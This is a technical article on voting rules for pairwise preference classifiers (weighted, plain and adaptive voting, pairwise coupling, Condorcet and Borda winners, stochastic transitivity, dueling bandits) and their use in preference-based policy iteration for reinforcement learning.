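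Minimising the Kendall criterion exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. An exhaustive search would have to check 3,628,800 rankings for ten actions and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty, while weighted voting only adds up each action's votes and sorts the totals. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that the number of labels is typically small to moderate, so the hardness result may not matter much in practice. An agent can switch between the two criteria without retraining because both use the same pairwise probabilities.

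### What pairwise probabilities leave open

An agent that takes one action might want the action most likely to be the best, but pairwise probabilities don't always identify it. Every pairwise probability is 0.5 if the true ranking is ABC or CBA with equal probability, and also if it is BAC or CAB with equal probability. But B is never ranked first in the ABC/CBA case, and it is ranked first half the time in the other. A rule that uses only the pairwise probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so it can't always find the action most likely to be the best.

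The same pair of mixes rules out other goals. To maximise the chance of getting the whole ranking right, the agent should predict ABC or CBA for one mix and BAC or CAB for the other, and these choices don't overlap. The best prediction also differs between the mixes when the goal is to minimise the sum of absolute rank differences, |t(a) − R(a)|. In the ABC/CBA mix, B is always second, so putting it there adds no error, and the total expected error is 2. With A or C in the middle, it is 3. In the BAC/CAB mix, A belongs in the middle instead. Squaring the differences removes this dependence on the mix, because the best prediction then depends only on the expected ranks, which are the same in both mixes.

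In the running example, the ambiguity is small. Every distribution over rankings that fits 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 puts A first with probability between 0.50 and 0.55, and B first with probability at most 0.45. A is therefore the most likely to be best, although B has the better expected rank.

The chance of being best matters most when the agent can try again. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, in *Learning Label Preferences*, consider a technician who tests possible causes of a fault one by one until he finds the right one. A good ranking puts the true cause near the top, and the order of the other causes doesn't matter. They call the true cause's position in the predicted ranking the position error. The best strategy is to test the most probable cause first and, after each failure, the most probable of the rest.

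To obtain these probabilities, they redefine the classifier's output for A over B as the probability that A is the best action, given that either A or B is. A classifier can learn this if its training data include only the states in which one of its two actions was the best. Recordings of an expert's chosen actions provide such data. The redefined outputs do distinguish between the two mixes, since the output for A over B is 1 in the ABC/CBA mix and 0 in the BAC/CAB mix.

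If P(a) is the probability that a is best, it must satisfy

(m − 1)·P(a) = Σ C(a ≻ b | s)·(P(a) + P(b)), summed over every b other than a.

There is one such equation for each action, and the probabilities must sum to 1. If the outputs 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 had this conditional meaning, the solution would be 0.38 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.13 for C, and the agent should choose B. The same three numbers favoured A when they were probabilities about rankings, so the best action depends on how the classifiers were trained.

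*Combining Predictions in Pairwise Classification* (Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy, 2009) describes two of this approach's difficulties. In a state where C is best, the classifier for A against B still estimates which of those two is best, although neither is and its training data contained no such states. The outputs can also contradict each other. In the example, the two outputs of 0.55 imply that B and C are equally likely to be best, while the output of 0.95 implies that B is nineteen times as likely as C, so the equations give a compromise.

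### Votes from unreliable classifiers

So far, an output of 0.55 has meant that the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time. But the classifier could also output 0.55 because it is unsure, even though the judge would always choose A in that state. Rounding the output to 1 would then be an improvement.

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz simulated this situation in *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning*. Five labels had one fixed true ranking, and each of the ten classifiers drew its output independently from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The curve peaked above one half for the label that truly ranked higher. They measured the distance between the predicted and true rankings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed), and averaged it over 100,000 runs.

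| Peak of the curve | Spread | Weighted voting | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.306 | 0.347 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.535 |

Plain voting was better when the classifiers were reliable, and weighted voting was better when they were not. Weighted voting is supposed to be optimal for the distance used here, which is based on squared rank differences, but that assumes the classifiers output the true probabilities, and these did not. With a fixed ranking, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, so plain voting recovers them by rounding reliable outputs.

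The same paper gives an example in which one wrong classifier changes the result. The true ranking of four labels is 1, 2, 3, 4, and five of the six classifiers are right, with outputs of 0.8 or 0.9. The sixth, which compares labels 1 and 4, wrongly gives label 1 only 0.1. Label 2 then wins the weighted vote, where the totals are 1.8, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1, and plain voting ties labels 1 and 2 at two votes each. Searching for the ranking that contradicts the outputs least (the Kendall criterion again) restores the correct order. In the simulations, this search did best when the classifiers were reliable, with an error of 0.001 at a peak of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1. Weighted voting did best in most of the noisier settings.

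Adaptive voting measures each classifier's reliability and adjusts its vote accordingly, since the right amount of rounding may depend on that reliability. Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy derive the method by assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent and that a classifier's output lies at distance d from the correct answer (0 or 1) with a probability density proportional to e^(−αd). A large α means that outputs far from the correct answer are rare. The method estimates a separate α for each classifier, preferably from data not used to train that classifier.

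If both answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns an output x for a over b into the probability

p(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(1 − 2x))).

The action's score is the product of these probabilities over all its rivals, and the action with the highest score wins. Suppose all three classifiers in the running example have α = 1. The output 0.55 becomes 0.52 and 0.95 becomes 0.71, and after rescaling to sum to 1 the scores are 0.37 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.18 for C. With α = 10, 0.55 becomes 0.73 and 0.95 becomes almost 1, and the rescaled scores are 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and nearly 0 for C. In this example, adaptive voting therefore agrees with weighted voting when the classifiers are weak and with plain voting when they are strong.

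Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy present the winner as the action most likely to be at the top of the ranking, given their assumptions. This is correct for three actions, but the proof has a gap for four or more. To find the probability that a is first, they sum the probabilities of all possible results among the remaining actions and treat the total as 1. With three remaining actions there are eight possible sets of results, but two of them are cycles and don't correspond to any ranking. The score is exactly the probability that a beats every rival, whether or not the other results are consistent. That seems a reasonable basis for choosing an action, but it can differ from the stated goal if the other actions form a strong cycle.

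The paper also uses adaptive voting to explain why weighted voting works well. For small α, the logarithm of p(a ≻ b) is close to αx plus a constant. If all the classifiers have a similar α, adding the logarithms gives α·k(s, a) plus a constant, so weighted voting ranks the actions in the same order as adaptive voting. For large α, the approximation holds only if the outputs are close to 0 or 1, which is why it failed for the outputs of 0.55 above.

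Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy tested the three rules on 17 standard classification data sets with three kinds of pairwise classifier. The table shows each rule's average rank by error rate, where 1 would mean the lowest error on every data set.

| Pairwise classifier | Adaptive | Plain | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.44 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.35 |
| Decision tree | 1.91 | 2.56 | 1.53 |

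Adaptive voting was significantly better than weighted voting only with neural networks, whose outputs fit the assumed distribution well. Even with neural networks, the two rules' error rates differed by less than one percentage point on 15 of the 17 data sets. The large difference was with nearest-neighbour classifiers on a vowel recognition task, where weighted voting had an error rate of 39.7% and both other rules had 7.3%.

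Decision trees produce only a few distinct outputs, which the distribution assumed by adaptive voting fits poorly. Because adaptive voting multiplies probabilities, one very low value can then rule out an action that every other classifier strongly supports, whereas in a sum it lowers the action's total by at most one vote. Weighted voting seems the safer default when nobody has checked how the outputs are distributed.

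### Pairwise coupling

Sometimes an agent needs a probability for each action as well as a winner. Hastie and Tibshirani get these probabilities by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the classifiers' outputs in each state. The fit chooses positive numbers p(a), summing to 1, so that p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) is as close as possible to the output for a over b. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Each pair is weighted by its number of training examples, so a classifier with little data has less influence.

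The fitting procedure starts from a guess and adjusts one action at a time. It multiplies p(a) by the ratio of the sum of the classifiers' outputs for a to the sum implied by the current values of p, then rescales all the values to sum to 1. So p(a) rises when the classifiers' sum is the larger of the two. Each step improves the fit, and the procedure stops when the two sums match for every action.

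For the running example with equal weights, the result is 0.34 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.14 for C. These values imply preference probabilities of 0.39 for A over B, 0.71 for A over C and 0.79 for B over C. The probabilities add up to the right weighted counts (0.39 + 0.71 = 1.10 for A), but the model reverses the original preference for A over B because it cannot reproduce all three outputs.

With equal weights, pairwise coupling always picks the same winner as weighted voting. When the fitting stops, the sum of p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) over all rivals b equals a's weighted count. A larger p(a) always means a larger sum, so the fitted values are in the same order as the weighted counts. An agent that only needs the winner can therefore skip the fitting. Unequal weights can change the winner, although Hastie and Tibshirani found that they have little effect unless the classes differ greatly in size.

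Their comparisons with plain voting are therefore also evidence about weighted voting. In one simulation they added random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the true conditional probabilities. Coupling picked the most probable class about 10% more often than plain voting when that class was 1.5 times as likely as the average one, and about 6% more often when it was 1.1 times as likely. Many of the true probabilities were at or near one half, where rounding can turn a small error into a whole misplaced vote. Plain voting did well in the opposite case, where the true probabilities were all 0 or 1. On most of their real data sets the difference was tiny. For instance, linear classifiers for handwritten digits had a test error of 5.3% with coupling and 5.5% with plain voting.

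### Finding the winner with fewer classifiers

An agent that only wants the winner can usually stop before it has run every classifier. Park and Fürnkranz, in *Efficient Pairwise Classification*, keep track of each action's loss, which is the number of votes it has missed so far. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every action's loss to 0.
2. Take the action a with the smallest loss. Among the actions it has not yet met, find the one with the smallest loss and call it b.
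3. Run the classifier for a against b. Add 1 − C(a ≻ b | s) to the loss of a, and C(a ≻ b | s) to the loss of b.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the action with the smallest loss has met all the others. That action is the winner.

The result is the same as with a full count, except in how ties are handled. An action's loss can only grow as more votes are counted, so once an action has been compared with all the others and still has the smallest loss, no other action can end with a smaller one.

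In the running example with plain voting, suppose the algorithm first compares A with B. B now has a loss of 1, while A and C have 0. If the algorithm next compares A with C, A has been compared with both alternatives and still has a loss of 0, so it wins after two evaluations. With weighted voting, the algorithm needs all three evaluations. A's two narrow wins each add 0.45 to its loss, bringing it to 0.90, while B has a loss of 0.55 and has not yet been compared with C. That comparison raises B's loss to 0.60, so B wins.

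The savings grow with the number of labels. On a letter recognition task with 26 labels and 325 classifiers, the algorithm ran between 42 and 48 classifiers on average, depending on their type. The minimum possible is 25, since the winner has to meet every rival. Park and Fürnkranz also simulated 100 labels, for which a full count takes 4,950 evaluations:

| Share of wrong pairwise answers | Average evaluations |
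|---|---|
| 0% | 190 |
| 5% | 530 |
| 20% | 1,684 |
| 50% (random guessing) | 3,772 |

Good classifiers quickly produce a clear leader, but poor ones spread the losses evenly, so the algorithm has to check more pairs. In the worst case, it has to check every pair.

A decision graph is faster still. It eliminates one label after each comparison, so it needs at most m − 1 evaluations, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best label. With decision trees on the letter task, its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 91.5% for voting. Park and Fürnkranz's algorithm avoids this loss of accuracy, but it identifies only the winner, so finding the runner-up takes further evaluations.

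## When does the action with the most votes match the true preference?

Wirth and colleagues justify voting by claiming that an action's count k(s, a) "correlates" with the judge's preference probability if the classifiers approximate that probability well. This claim is imprecise because a preference probability is defined for a pair of actions, not for a single action. It can be made exact for a single state. Let P(a ≻ b) be the probability that the judge prefers a to b in that state, and suppose every classifier outputs exactly this value. Under weighted voting, k(s, a) is then the Borda score of a, which is the sum of P(a ≻ b) over all other actions b. Dividing this score by m − 1, the number of other actions, gives the probability that the judge prefers a to another action drawn uniformly at random. Under plain voting, k(s, a) is the number of actions b for which P(a ≻ b) > 1/2.

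Whether the action with the most votes is the one the judge likes best depends on how consistent the pairwise preference probabilities are with one another and how accurately the classifiers estimate them.

### A consistent judge

If the judge has a strict ranking and always answers according to it, and every classifier is right, each action gets one vote for every action ranked below it. Sorting the actions by vote count therefore reproduces the ranking. The two voting rules agree in this case because all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

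The converse holds for plain voting, so if the counts are m − 1, m − 2, …, 0, the predictions contain no cycle. The top action beats all the others. The second loses to the top action, so it must beat all the remaining actions to get m − 2 votes, and so on down the list. If two actions have the same plain count, and no output is exactly one half, the predictions contain a cycle. One cannot tell from the counts whether the judge or a classifier caused the cycle.

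### Condorcet winners and Borda scores

Most judges sometimes change their answer, so the probability that a judge prefers one action to another lies between 0 and 1. An action is the Condorcet winner if the judge prefers it to each other action with probability above one half. If a Condorcet winner exists and every classifier's estimate is on the correct side of one half, plain voting finds it. Of m actions, the winner gets m − 1 votes, while every other action loses to the winner and so gets at most m − 2.

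The action with the most votes can match the true preference even when the other actions have no consistent order. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four actions. One always wins, and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Counting how many other actions each one usually beats gives 3, 1, 1 and 1.

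Weighted voting can miss the Condorcet winner, as Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier three-action example (0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C and 0.95 for B over C), A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score because it beats a random alternative 70% of the time, compared with 55% for A. Either could reasonably be called "the truly preferred action", so before choosing a voting rule, a designer has to decide whether to favor the action that is preferred to each alternative or the one with the highest average win rate.

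The counts in the weighted vote add up to m(m−1)/2, so the average is (m−1)/2. A Condorcet winner beats every other action more than half the time, so its count is always above average. By the same argument, an action that loses to every other action is always below average, so neither rule can choose it. A Condorcet winner can still come second to last. Suppose there are ten actions and A beats each of the others 51% of the time. Eight of the others are evenly matched among themselves but beat the tenth 99% of the time. A then has a count of 4.59, the eight have 4.98 each, and the tenth has 0.57.

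### Strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers who work on dueling bandits have studied when the two winners coincide. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, observes which one wins a noisy comparison, and tries to find the best arm. Wirth and colleagues point out that each state of a preference-based reinforcement learning problem resembles a dueling bandit with the actions as arms, although the agent also has to act well over a sequence of states. The arm that beats the most others is called the Copeland winner, so plain voting is a way to find the Copeland winner, and weighted voting is a way to find the Borda winner.

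Bengs and colleagues classify algorithms by their assumptions about the preference probabilities. Several of these assumptions differ in how strongly the judge must prefer option a to option c when a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time.

| Form of stochastic transitivity | Requirement | Three-action example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | P(a ≻ c) is at least one half | holds |
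| Moderate | P(a ≻ c) is at least the smaller of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) | holds, with equality |
| Relaxed | P(a ≻ c) − ½ is at least γ times the larger of P(a ≻ b) − ½ and P(b ≻ c) − ½, for some γ below 1 | holds if γ is at most 1/9 |
| Strong | P(a ≻ c) is at least the larger of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) | fails, since 0.55 is less than 0.95 |

*Is Complexity the Problem?*, a 2026 paper on human choice, uses a slightly stricter moderate form, which requires P(a ≻ c) to exceed the smaller of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) unless all three probabilities are equal. The example violates this version, but raising P(A ≻ C) to 0.56 satisfies it, and B still wins the weighted vote by 1.40 to 1.11.

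The weak form is enough for plain voting. As *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains, it puts the options in a total order, apart from ties, and the option at the top is a Condorcet winner. For weighted voting to agree, the strong form is sufficient. To prove this, suppose that the judge prefers a to b with probability above one half, and take any third action c. Then a does at least as well as b against c:

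- If b is at least even with c, strong transitivity gives P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ c) directly.
- If b loses to c but a does not, then P(a ≻ c) ≥ ½ > P(b ≻ c).
- If both lose to c, then c beats a and a beats b, so P(c ≻ b) ≥ P(c ≻ a). This is the same as P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ c).

Every term in the following sum over c is therefore at least zero:

k(s, a) − k(s, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a) + Σ [P(a ≻ c) − P(b ≻ c)] ≥ 2·P(a ≻ b) − 1 > 0.

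So a has the higher weighted count whenever it beats b, and if no pair is exactly even, the two rules give the same ranking. If P(A ≻ C) in the example were 0.95, A would win the weighted vote by 1.50 to 1.40, a lead of 0.10, which equals 2 × 0.55 − 1.

Strong transitivity is sufficient but not necessary for the two rules to give the same ranking. When no pair is even and there are no cycles, the rankings match exactly when a has a higher Borda score than b whenever a beats b. Bengs and colleagues call this the low-noise model and show that a total order does not guarantee it. In their example, the first of four actions always wins, the second beats the third and the fourth 60% of the time each, and the third always beats the fourth. The weighted counts are 3, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so weighted voting picks the right winner but ranks the third action above the second.

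An even weaker condition is enough if the agent only needs to find the winner. If one action does better against every opponent than each of its rivals does, it wins under both rules, even if preferences among the other actions form a cycle.

Models that give each option a score satisfy the strong form. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the probability of preferring one option to another rises with the difference between their scores. If a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, the difference between a and c is at least as large as the difference between a and b or between b and c. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) notes that models in which people choose by utility plus a random error imply the weak, moderate and strong forms.

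The Mallows model gives the same result without scores. It assumes that the judge's ranking varies around a central ranking, and that a ranking's probability is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central one and φ is at most 1. With φ = 0.5, an action beats the one just below it in the central ranking 67% of the time, the one two places below it 76%, and the one three places below it 84%. These percentages follow from the formula that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) give in an earlier version of the dueling-bandit survey. The probability grows with the distance, as strong transitivity requires.

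Strong transitivity also makes the probabilities easier to learn, because each comparison then gives information about other pairs. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong form, the best achievable estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows. According to the paper, the moderate and weak forms "do not permit meaningful estimation". Easier estimation is a good reason to want strong transitivity, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

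### Adding and removing actions

If the designer removes C from the three-action example, the judge still prefers A to B with probability 0.55. But the weighted counts are now 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so weighted voting chooses A instead of B, even though C had no real chance of winning.

Adding poor actions has the opposite effect. If the list contains n actions that resemble C, A's count is 0.55 + 0.55n and B's is 0.45 + 0.95n, so B's lead grows with every copy. In a medical setting, adding several harmful doses to the list could change which sensible treatment the agent recommends.

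This can't happen when options have fixed rewards. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that eliminating an option from an ordinary bandit leaves the other options' rewards unchanged, while eliminating an opponent from a dueling bandit changes the survivors' average scores, even though every pairwise probability stays the same.

A Condorcet winner stays the Condorcet winner no matter which rivals the designer removes, so plain voting on correct majorities avoids this problem as long as the list includes one. An agent can also find the Condorcet winner from weighted counts by repeatedly removing the action with the lowest count and recounting until one action is left. The Condorcet winner is never removed because its count is always above average. In the example, the agent removes C first and then B.

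Beat-the-Mean, a dueling-bandit algorithm by Yue and Joachims (2011), does something similar while still collecting comparisons. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the algorithm compares each option with random opponents from the remaining options, and eliminates an option once another has a significantly higher win rate. To find the Borda winner of the original list, an algorithm has to keep using the eliminated options as opponents, as the one in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) does.

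### Cycles

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Every action has one plain vote and a weighted count of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so all three are tied under both rules. No other way of counting would break the tie, because each action beats one rival 60% of the time and loses to the other 60% of the time. Whichever action the agent picks, the judge will usually prefer one of the others. If the agent instead picks each action with equal probability, the judge prefers its choice to any fixed action half the time, counting identical actions as half a win.

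Consistent rankings can add up to such a cycle, as with the three search engines earlier. Suppose that the judge's ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB 80% of the time, with equal probability, and one of the reverse orders, CBA, ACB or BAC, the other 20%, also with equal probability. A comes ahead of B in two of the first three rankings and one of the last three, so the probability of A over B is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B over C and for C over A.

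If the pairwise preferences in a three-way cycle differ in strength, weighted voting usually produces a winner, but one of the other two actions is still preferred to that winner in more than half of comparisons.

### Are human choices transitive?

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) tested weak stochastic transitivity by having each of eight subjects choose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with decoy choices in between. He found violations in at least two of the eight, even after allowing for sampling error, according to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), which reanalyses his data together with later data from 18 other subjects. Tversky designed the experiment to test for violations, so it shows that people can have cyclic preferences but gives little evidence of how common these are in ordinary decisions.

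With only 20 repetitions, an apparent cycle can also arise by chance. A subject who chooses one gamble with probability 0.55 will choose it fewer than ten times in about a quarter of series of 20 choices.

According to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), statistical tests typically take transitivity as the starting hypothesis and look for evidence against it. If a test finds none, concluding that the choices are transitive could be a mistake, because there may be too little data. The theory behind these tests also assumes that no preference probability is exactly one half, which excludes people who are indifferent between two options.

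Trained judges seem to come closer to transitivity. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022), a paper on information retrieval, cites earlier experiments in which the preference judgments of dedicated assessors were "very nearly transitive", and on this basis assumes strong stochastic transitivity. This assumption goes beyond the evidence, because near-transitive judgments support only the weak form, and the strong form also restricts how large the probabilities are. The judge in the three-action example violates the strong form even though their preferences contain no cycles.

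Probabilities like those in the example could plausibly arise in medicine. Suppose A is surgery, B is a drug, and C is the same drug with an added side effect. A physician who finds surgery and drugs hard to compare might choose surgery over either drug 55% of the time, but would almost always choose B over C. So plain and weighted voting could well disagree in practice, even for a judge whose majority preferences never form a cycle.

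### How much classifier error the vote can absorb

Suppose every classifier's output is within ε of the true probability. A weighted count adds up m − 1 outputs, so it is within (m−1)ε of the true Borda score. In the worst case, the true leader's count is too low by this amount and a rival's is too high by as much. The action with the highest true Borda score therefore wins the weighted vote if its true lead is greater than 2(m−1)ε. The agent sees only the estimated counts, but the same threshold applies to them. If the estimated lead is greater than 2(m−1)ε, the estimated winner has the highest true Borda score.

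In the three-action example, B leads A by 0.30, so errors below 0.30/4 = 0.075 can't change the result. With errors of exactly 0.075, the outputs could be 0.625 for A over B, 0.625 for A over C and 0.875 for B over C, which would tie A and B at 1.25 each. With ten actions, a lead of 0.30 is guaranteed to hold only if errors are below 0.30/18, or about 0.017.

This bound assumes that every error reduces the winner's lead. If the errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ, the error in the difference between two counts has standard deviation σ√(2m), because most of the errors cancel. With ten actions and σ = 0.05, this is about 0.22, while the worst case for errors of size 0.05 is 0.90. Classifiers trained on answers from the same judge may well share errors, so the actual error in the difference is probably between these figures.

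If there is a Condorcet winner, plain voting only requires the m − 1 classifiers that compare it with its rivals to be on the right side of one half. With ten actions, that is nine classifiers out of 45. The other 36 can all be wrong, because the winner has nine votes and each rival can have at most eight. But one mistake among those nine classifiers can change the result. If the other classifiers follow a strict order, wrongly preferring second place to first makes second place the winner, and any other mistake against first place leaves the top two tied. If each classifier is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

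Under strong stochastic transitivity, both rules would choose the same action if the estimated probabilities were exact, so we can compare how much error each tolerates. Plain voting finds the Condorcet winner a if ε is less than P(a ≻ b) − ½ for every rival b. Under weighted voting, a leads each rival b by at least 2·P(a ≻ b) − 1, so a is sure to win if (m−1)ε is less than P(a ≻ b) − ½ for every b. With ten actions and errors of up to 0.02, plain voting is guaranteed to find a if it beats each rival more than 52% of the time, while the guarantee for weighted voting requires more than 68%. Weighted voting often does better than its guarantee, as it did with noisy classifiers in Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's simulations.

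Narrow majorities are the hardest to identify correctly. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe confidence intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. At a confidence level of 95%, it takes about ten comparisons to distinguish an observed preference of 0.95 from one half, but about 740 to distinguish one of 0.55. In the three-action example, A is the Condorcet winner only because it beats each of the other two actions with a preference of 0.55.

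### States unlike the training data

The bounds above need an ε that holds in the state where the agent is acting. Test accuracy and calibration error are averages over many states, so they don't provide one, especially if the state is unlike those in the training data.

Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy argue that in label ranking every classifier is "competent" for every input, because each input has a true order of all the labels. But a classifier may have no data from which to learn the true order of its two labels. Suppose a physician compares a high dose with no dose only for patients whose tumour size is between 1 and 2. A logistic classifier learns to output σ(2(x − 1.5)) for the high dose, where x is the tumour size and σ is the logistic function. At size 2, the output is 0.73. At size 5, far outside the data, it is 0.999, so the high dose receives almost a whole vote even though the training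 data included no comparable patients.

Adaptive voting would not correct this, because it estimates one reliability for each classifier and applies it in every state. The errors may not cancel either, since a patient who is unusual for one classifier is likely to be unusual for most of the others. The agent could instead move an output towards one half when a state is far from that classifier's training data. This reduces the effect of the errors, but it also ignores whatever the classifier learned correctly about such states.

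### When some pairs are compared more often

The classifiers give each pair one vote, however many comparisons went into it. A simpler method would skip the classifiers and count how often each action has won in a given state, but this can favor the wrong action if some pairs come up more often than others. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with 0.8 and B to C with 0.7. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, and A is the best action by either standard. The wins below match the probabilities exactly, but the number of comparisons differs between pairs.

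| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B and C | 400 | 280 | 120 |

B has 320 wins and A has 68. Dividing by the number of comparisons still makes B look better, at 64% to A's 62%, because B has mostly faced C, the weakest action. Weighted voting adds each action's win rates against the others, which gives 1.4 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.5 for C.

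Many algorithms are designed to compare some pairs more often than others. Relative UCB (Zoghi et al., 2014) keeps a list of options that could still be the Condorcet winner, picks one at random, and compares it with the opponent that seems most likely to beat it. This lowers the win rates of good options because they are compared with strong opponents.

One remedy is to draw every opponent at random with equal probability. An option's average win rate then estimates its Borda score divided by m − 1, and the learner can treat each win as an ordinary reward of 1. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* instead uses importance weighting, which divides each result by the probability of choosing that opponent. In the table, 80% of B's comparisons were against C and 20% against A, so a win over C counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a win over A counts 1/0.2 = 5. B's average is (280 × 1.25 + 40 × 5)/500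 = 1.1, which is the correct weighted count. For A, a win over B counts 1.1 and a win over C counts 11, so A's average is 154/110 = 1.4. But A's score now depends heavily on its ten comparisons with C, and one more win among them would raise it by 0.1.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that even the win rate for a single pair can be biased if earlier results determine when the comparisons stop. Suppose two actions are evenly matched, and the learner compares them a second time only if the first action wins the first comparison. The first action's observed win rate is 0 with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼ and ½ with probability ¼, so it averages 0.375, although the action's true probability of winning is 0.5.

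### What the assumptions save

A learner may need fewer comparisons if it can rely on stronger assumptions. Busa-Fekete and colleagues collect results from Falahatgar and colleagues (2017) on how the number of comparisons grows with the number of options, m, when the learner accepts a nearly correct answer. One result assumes the stochastic triangle inequality, under which P(a ≻ c) − ½ is at most the sum of P(a ≻ b) − ½ and P(b ≻ c) − ½ whenever a ranks above b and b above c.

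| Assumption and target | Best option | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity, majority order | m | at least m² |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality, majority order | m | m·log m·(log log m)³ |
| No assumption, Borda scores | m | m·log m |

The last row favours the Borda score, which always exists and which a learner can estimate without assuming any kind of transitivity. But the table leaves out constant factors, which can be very large for Borda scores. Suppose there are 100 options, the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, and A and B do equally well against the other 98. Their win rates against random opponents then differ by only 0.6/99, or about 0.006. By the same Hoeffding bound as before, separating them takes about 200,000 comparisons for each option, whereas comparing A with B directly takes about 20. Jamieson and colleagues (2015) studied problems of this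 kind, with a few similar leading options and many that always lose to them. Their algorithm looks for a small set of opponents against which two options perform differently, and uses those opponents to decide between them.

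## How are votes used to improve behaviour over many steps, and how well has it worked?

Voting picks an action in a single state, but how good that action is depends on what the agent does afterwards. Preference-based approximate policy iteration, developed by Fürnkranz and colleagues, handles this in rounds. In each round, a simulator is used to find which actions turn out best if the agent keeps its current behaviour afterwards, and the pairwise classifiers learn from the results. The classifiers' votes then determine how the agent behaves in the next round.

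### The policy iteration loop

The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a set of sample states.
2. In each sample state, simulate several roll-outs for every action under the current policy.
3. For each pair of actions, compare the roll-outs of one with those of the other. If one action does clearly better, record that it is preferred in this state. If not, record nothing.
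4. Train the pairwise classifiers on the recorded preferences.
5. Define the new policy: in any state, run the classifiers and take the action with the most votes.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new policy. Stop when the policy no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

One round may not be enough, as the two-state task from the first section shows. There, action a earns 1, while action b leads to a second state, where c earns 10 and d earns nothing. If the current policy takes d, the first round corrects only the choice in the second state, and b doesn't beat a until the second round. In a longer task, each round may correct only one more decision, working backwards from the end.

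If the comparisons concern expected return, the policy improvement theorem explains why the loop makes progress. Let V(s) be the expected return of the current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected return from taking a once and then following the current policy. Suppose the new policy always takes an action with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s). Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout. By the same argument, two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, and so on, so the new policy is at least as good from every state. But a classifier can choose wrongly in states that were not in the sample, and then the policy may get worse. In their first study, Fürnkranz and colleagues stopped a run as soon as performance fell.

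The method needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state and try every action there. This is easy with a computer model of a disease but impossible with a real patient. The method also requires a lot of simulation. With 100 sample states, five actions and 50 roll-outs per action, one round requires 25,000 roll-outs. Each roll-out must continue to the end of the task or to a distant step limit, because the comparisons must be about long-run outcomes. With a limit of 1,500 steps, one round can take up to 37.5 million simulated steps.

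The need for fresh roll-outs also makes it harder to use existing comparisons, such as the annotated chess games described earlier. Fürnkranz and colleagues planned to merge such annotations with preferences from roll-outs. They noted that roll-outs with an imperfect policy are considerably less reliable in chess than in games like Go, so the annotations would be especially useful in chess.

It is not entirely clear which voting rule the algorithm used. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe weighted voting, but Wirth and colleagues later described the same algorithm as counting binary votes. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran two studies, but neither compares the rules.

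### Winning more often and earning more

Step 3 does not define what it means for one action to do better than another. If the simulator provides numerical rewards, the algorithm can compare average returns. If a judge can only say which of two roll-outs is better, the algorithm has to count wins. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), the conference version of the work, defines action a as preferred to b if a roll-out that begins with a is more likely to beat one that begins with b than to lose to it.

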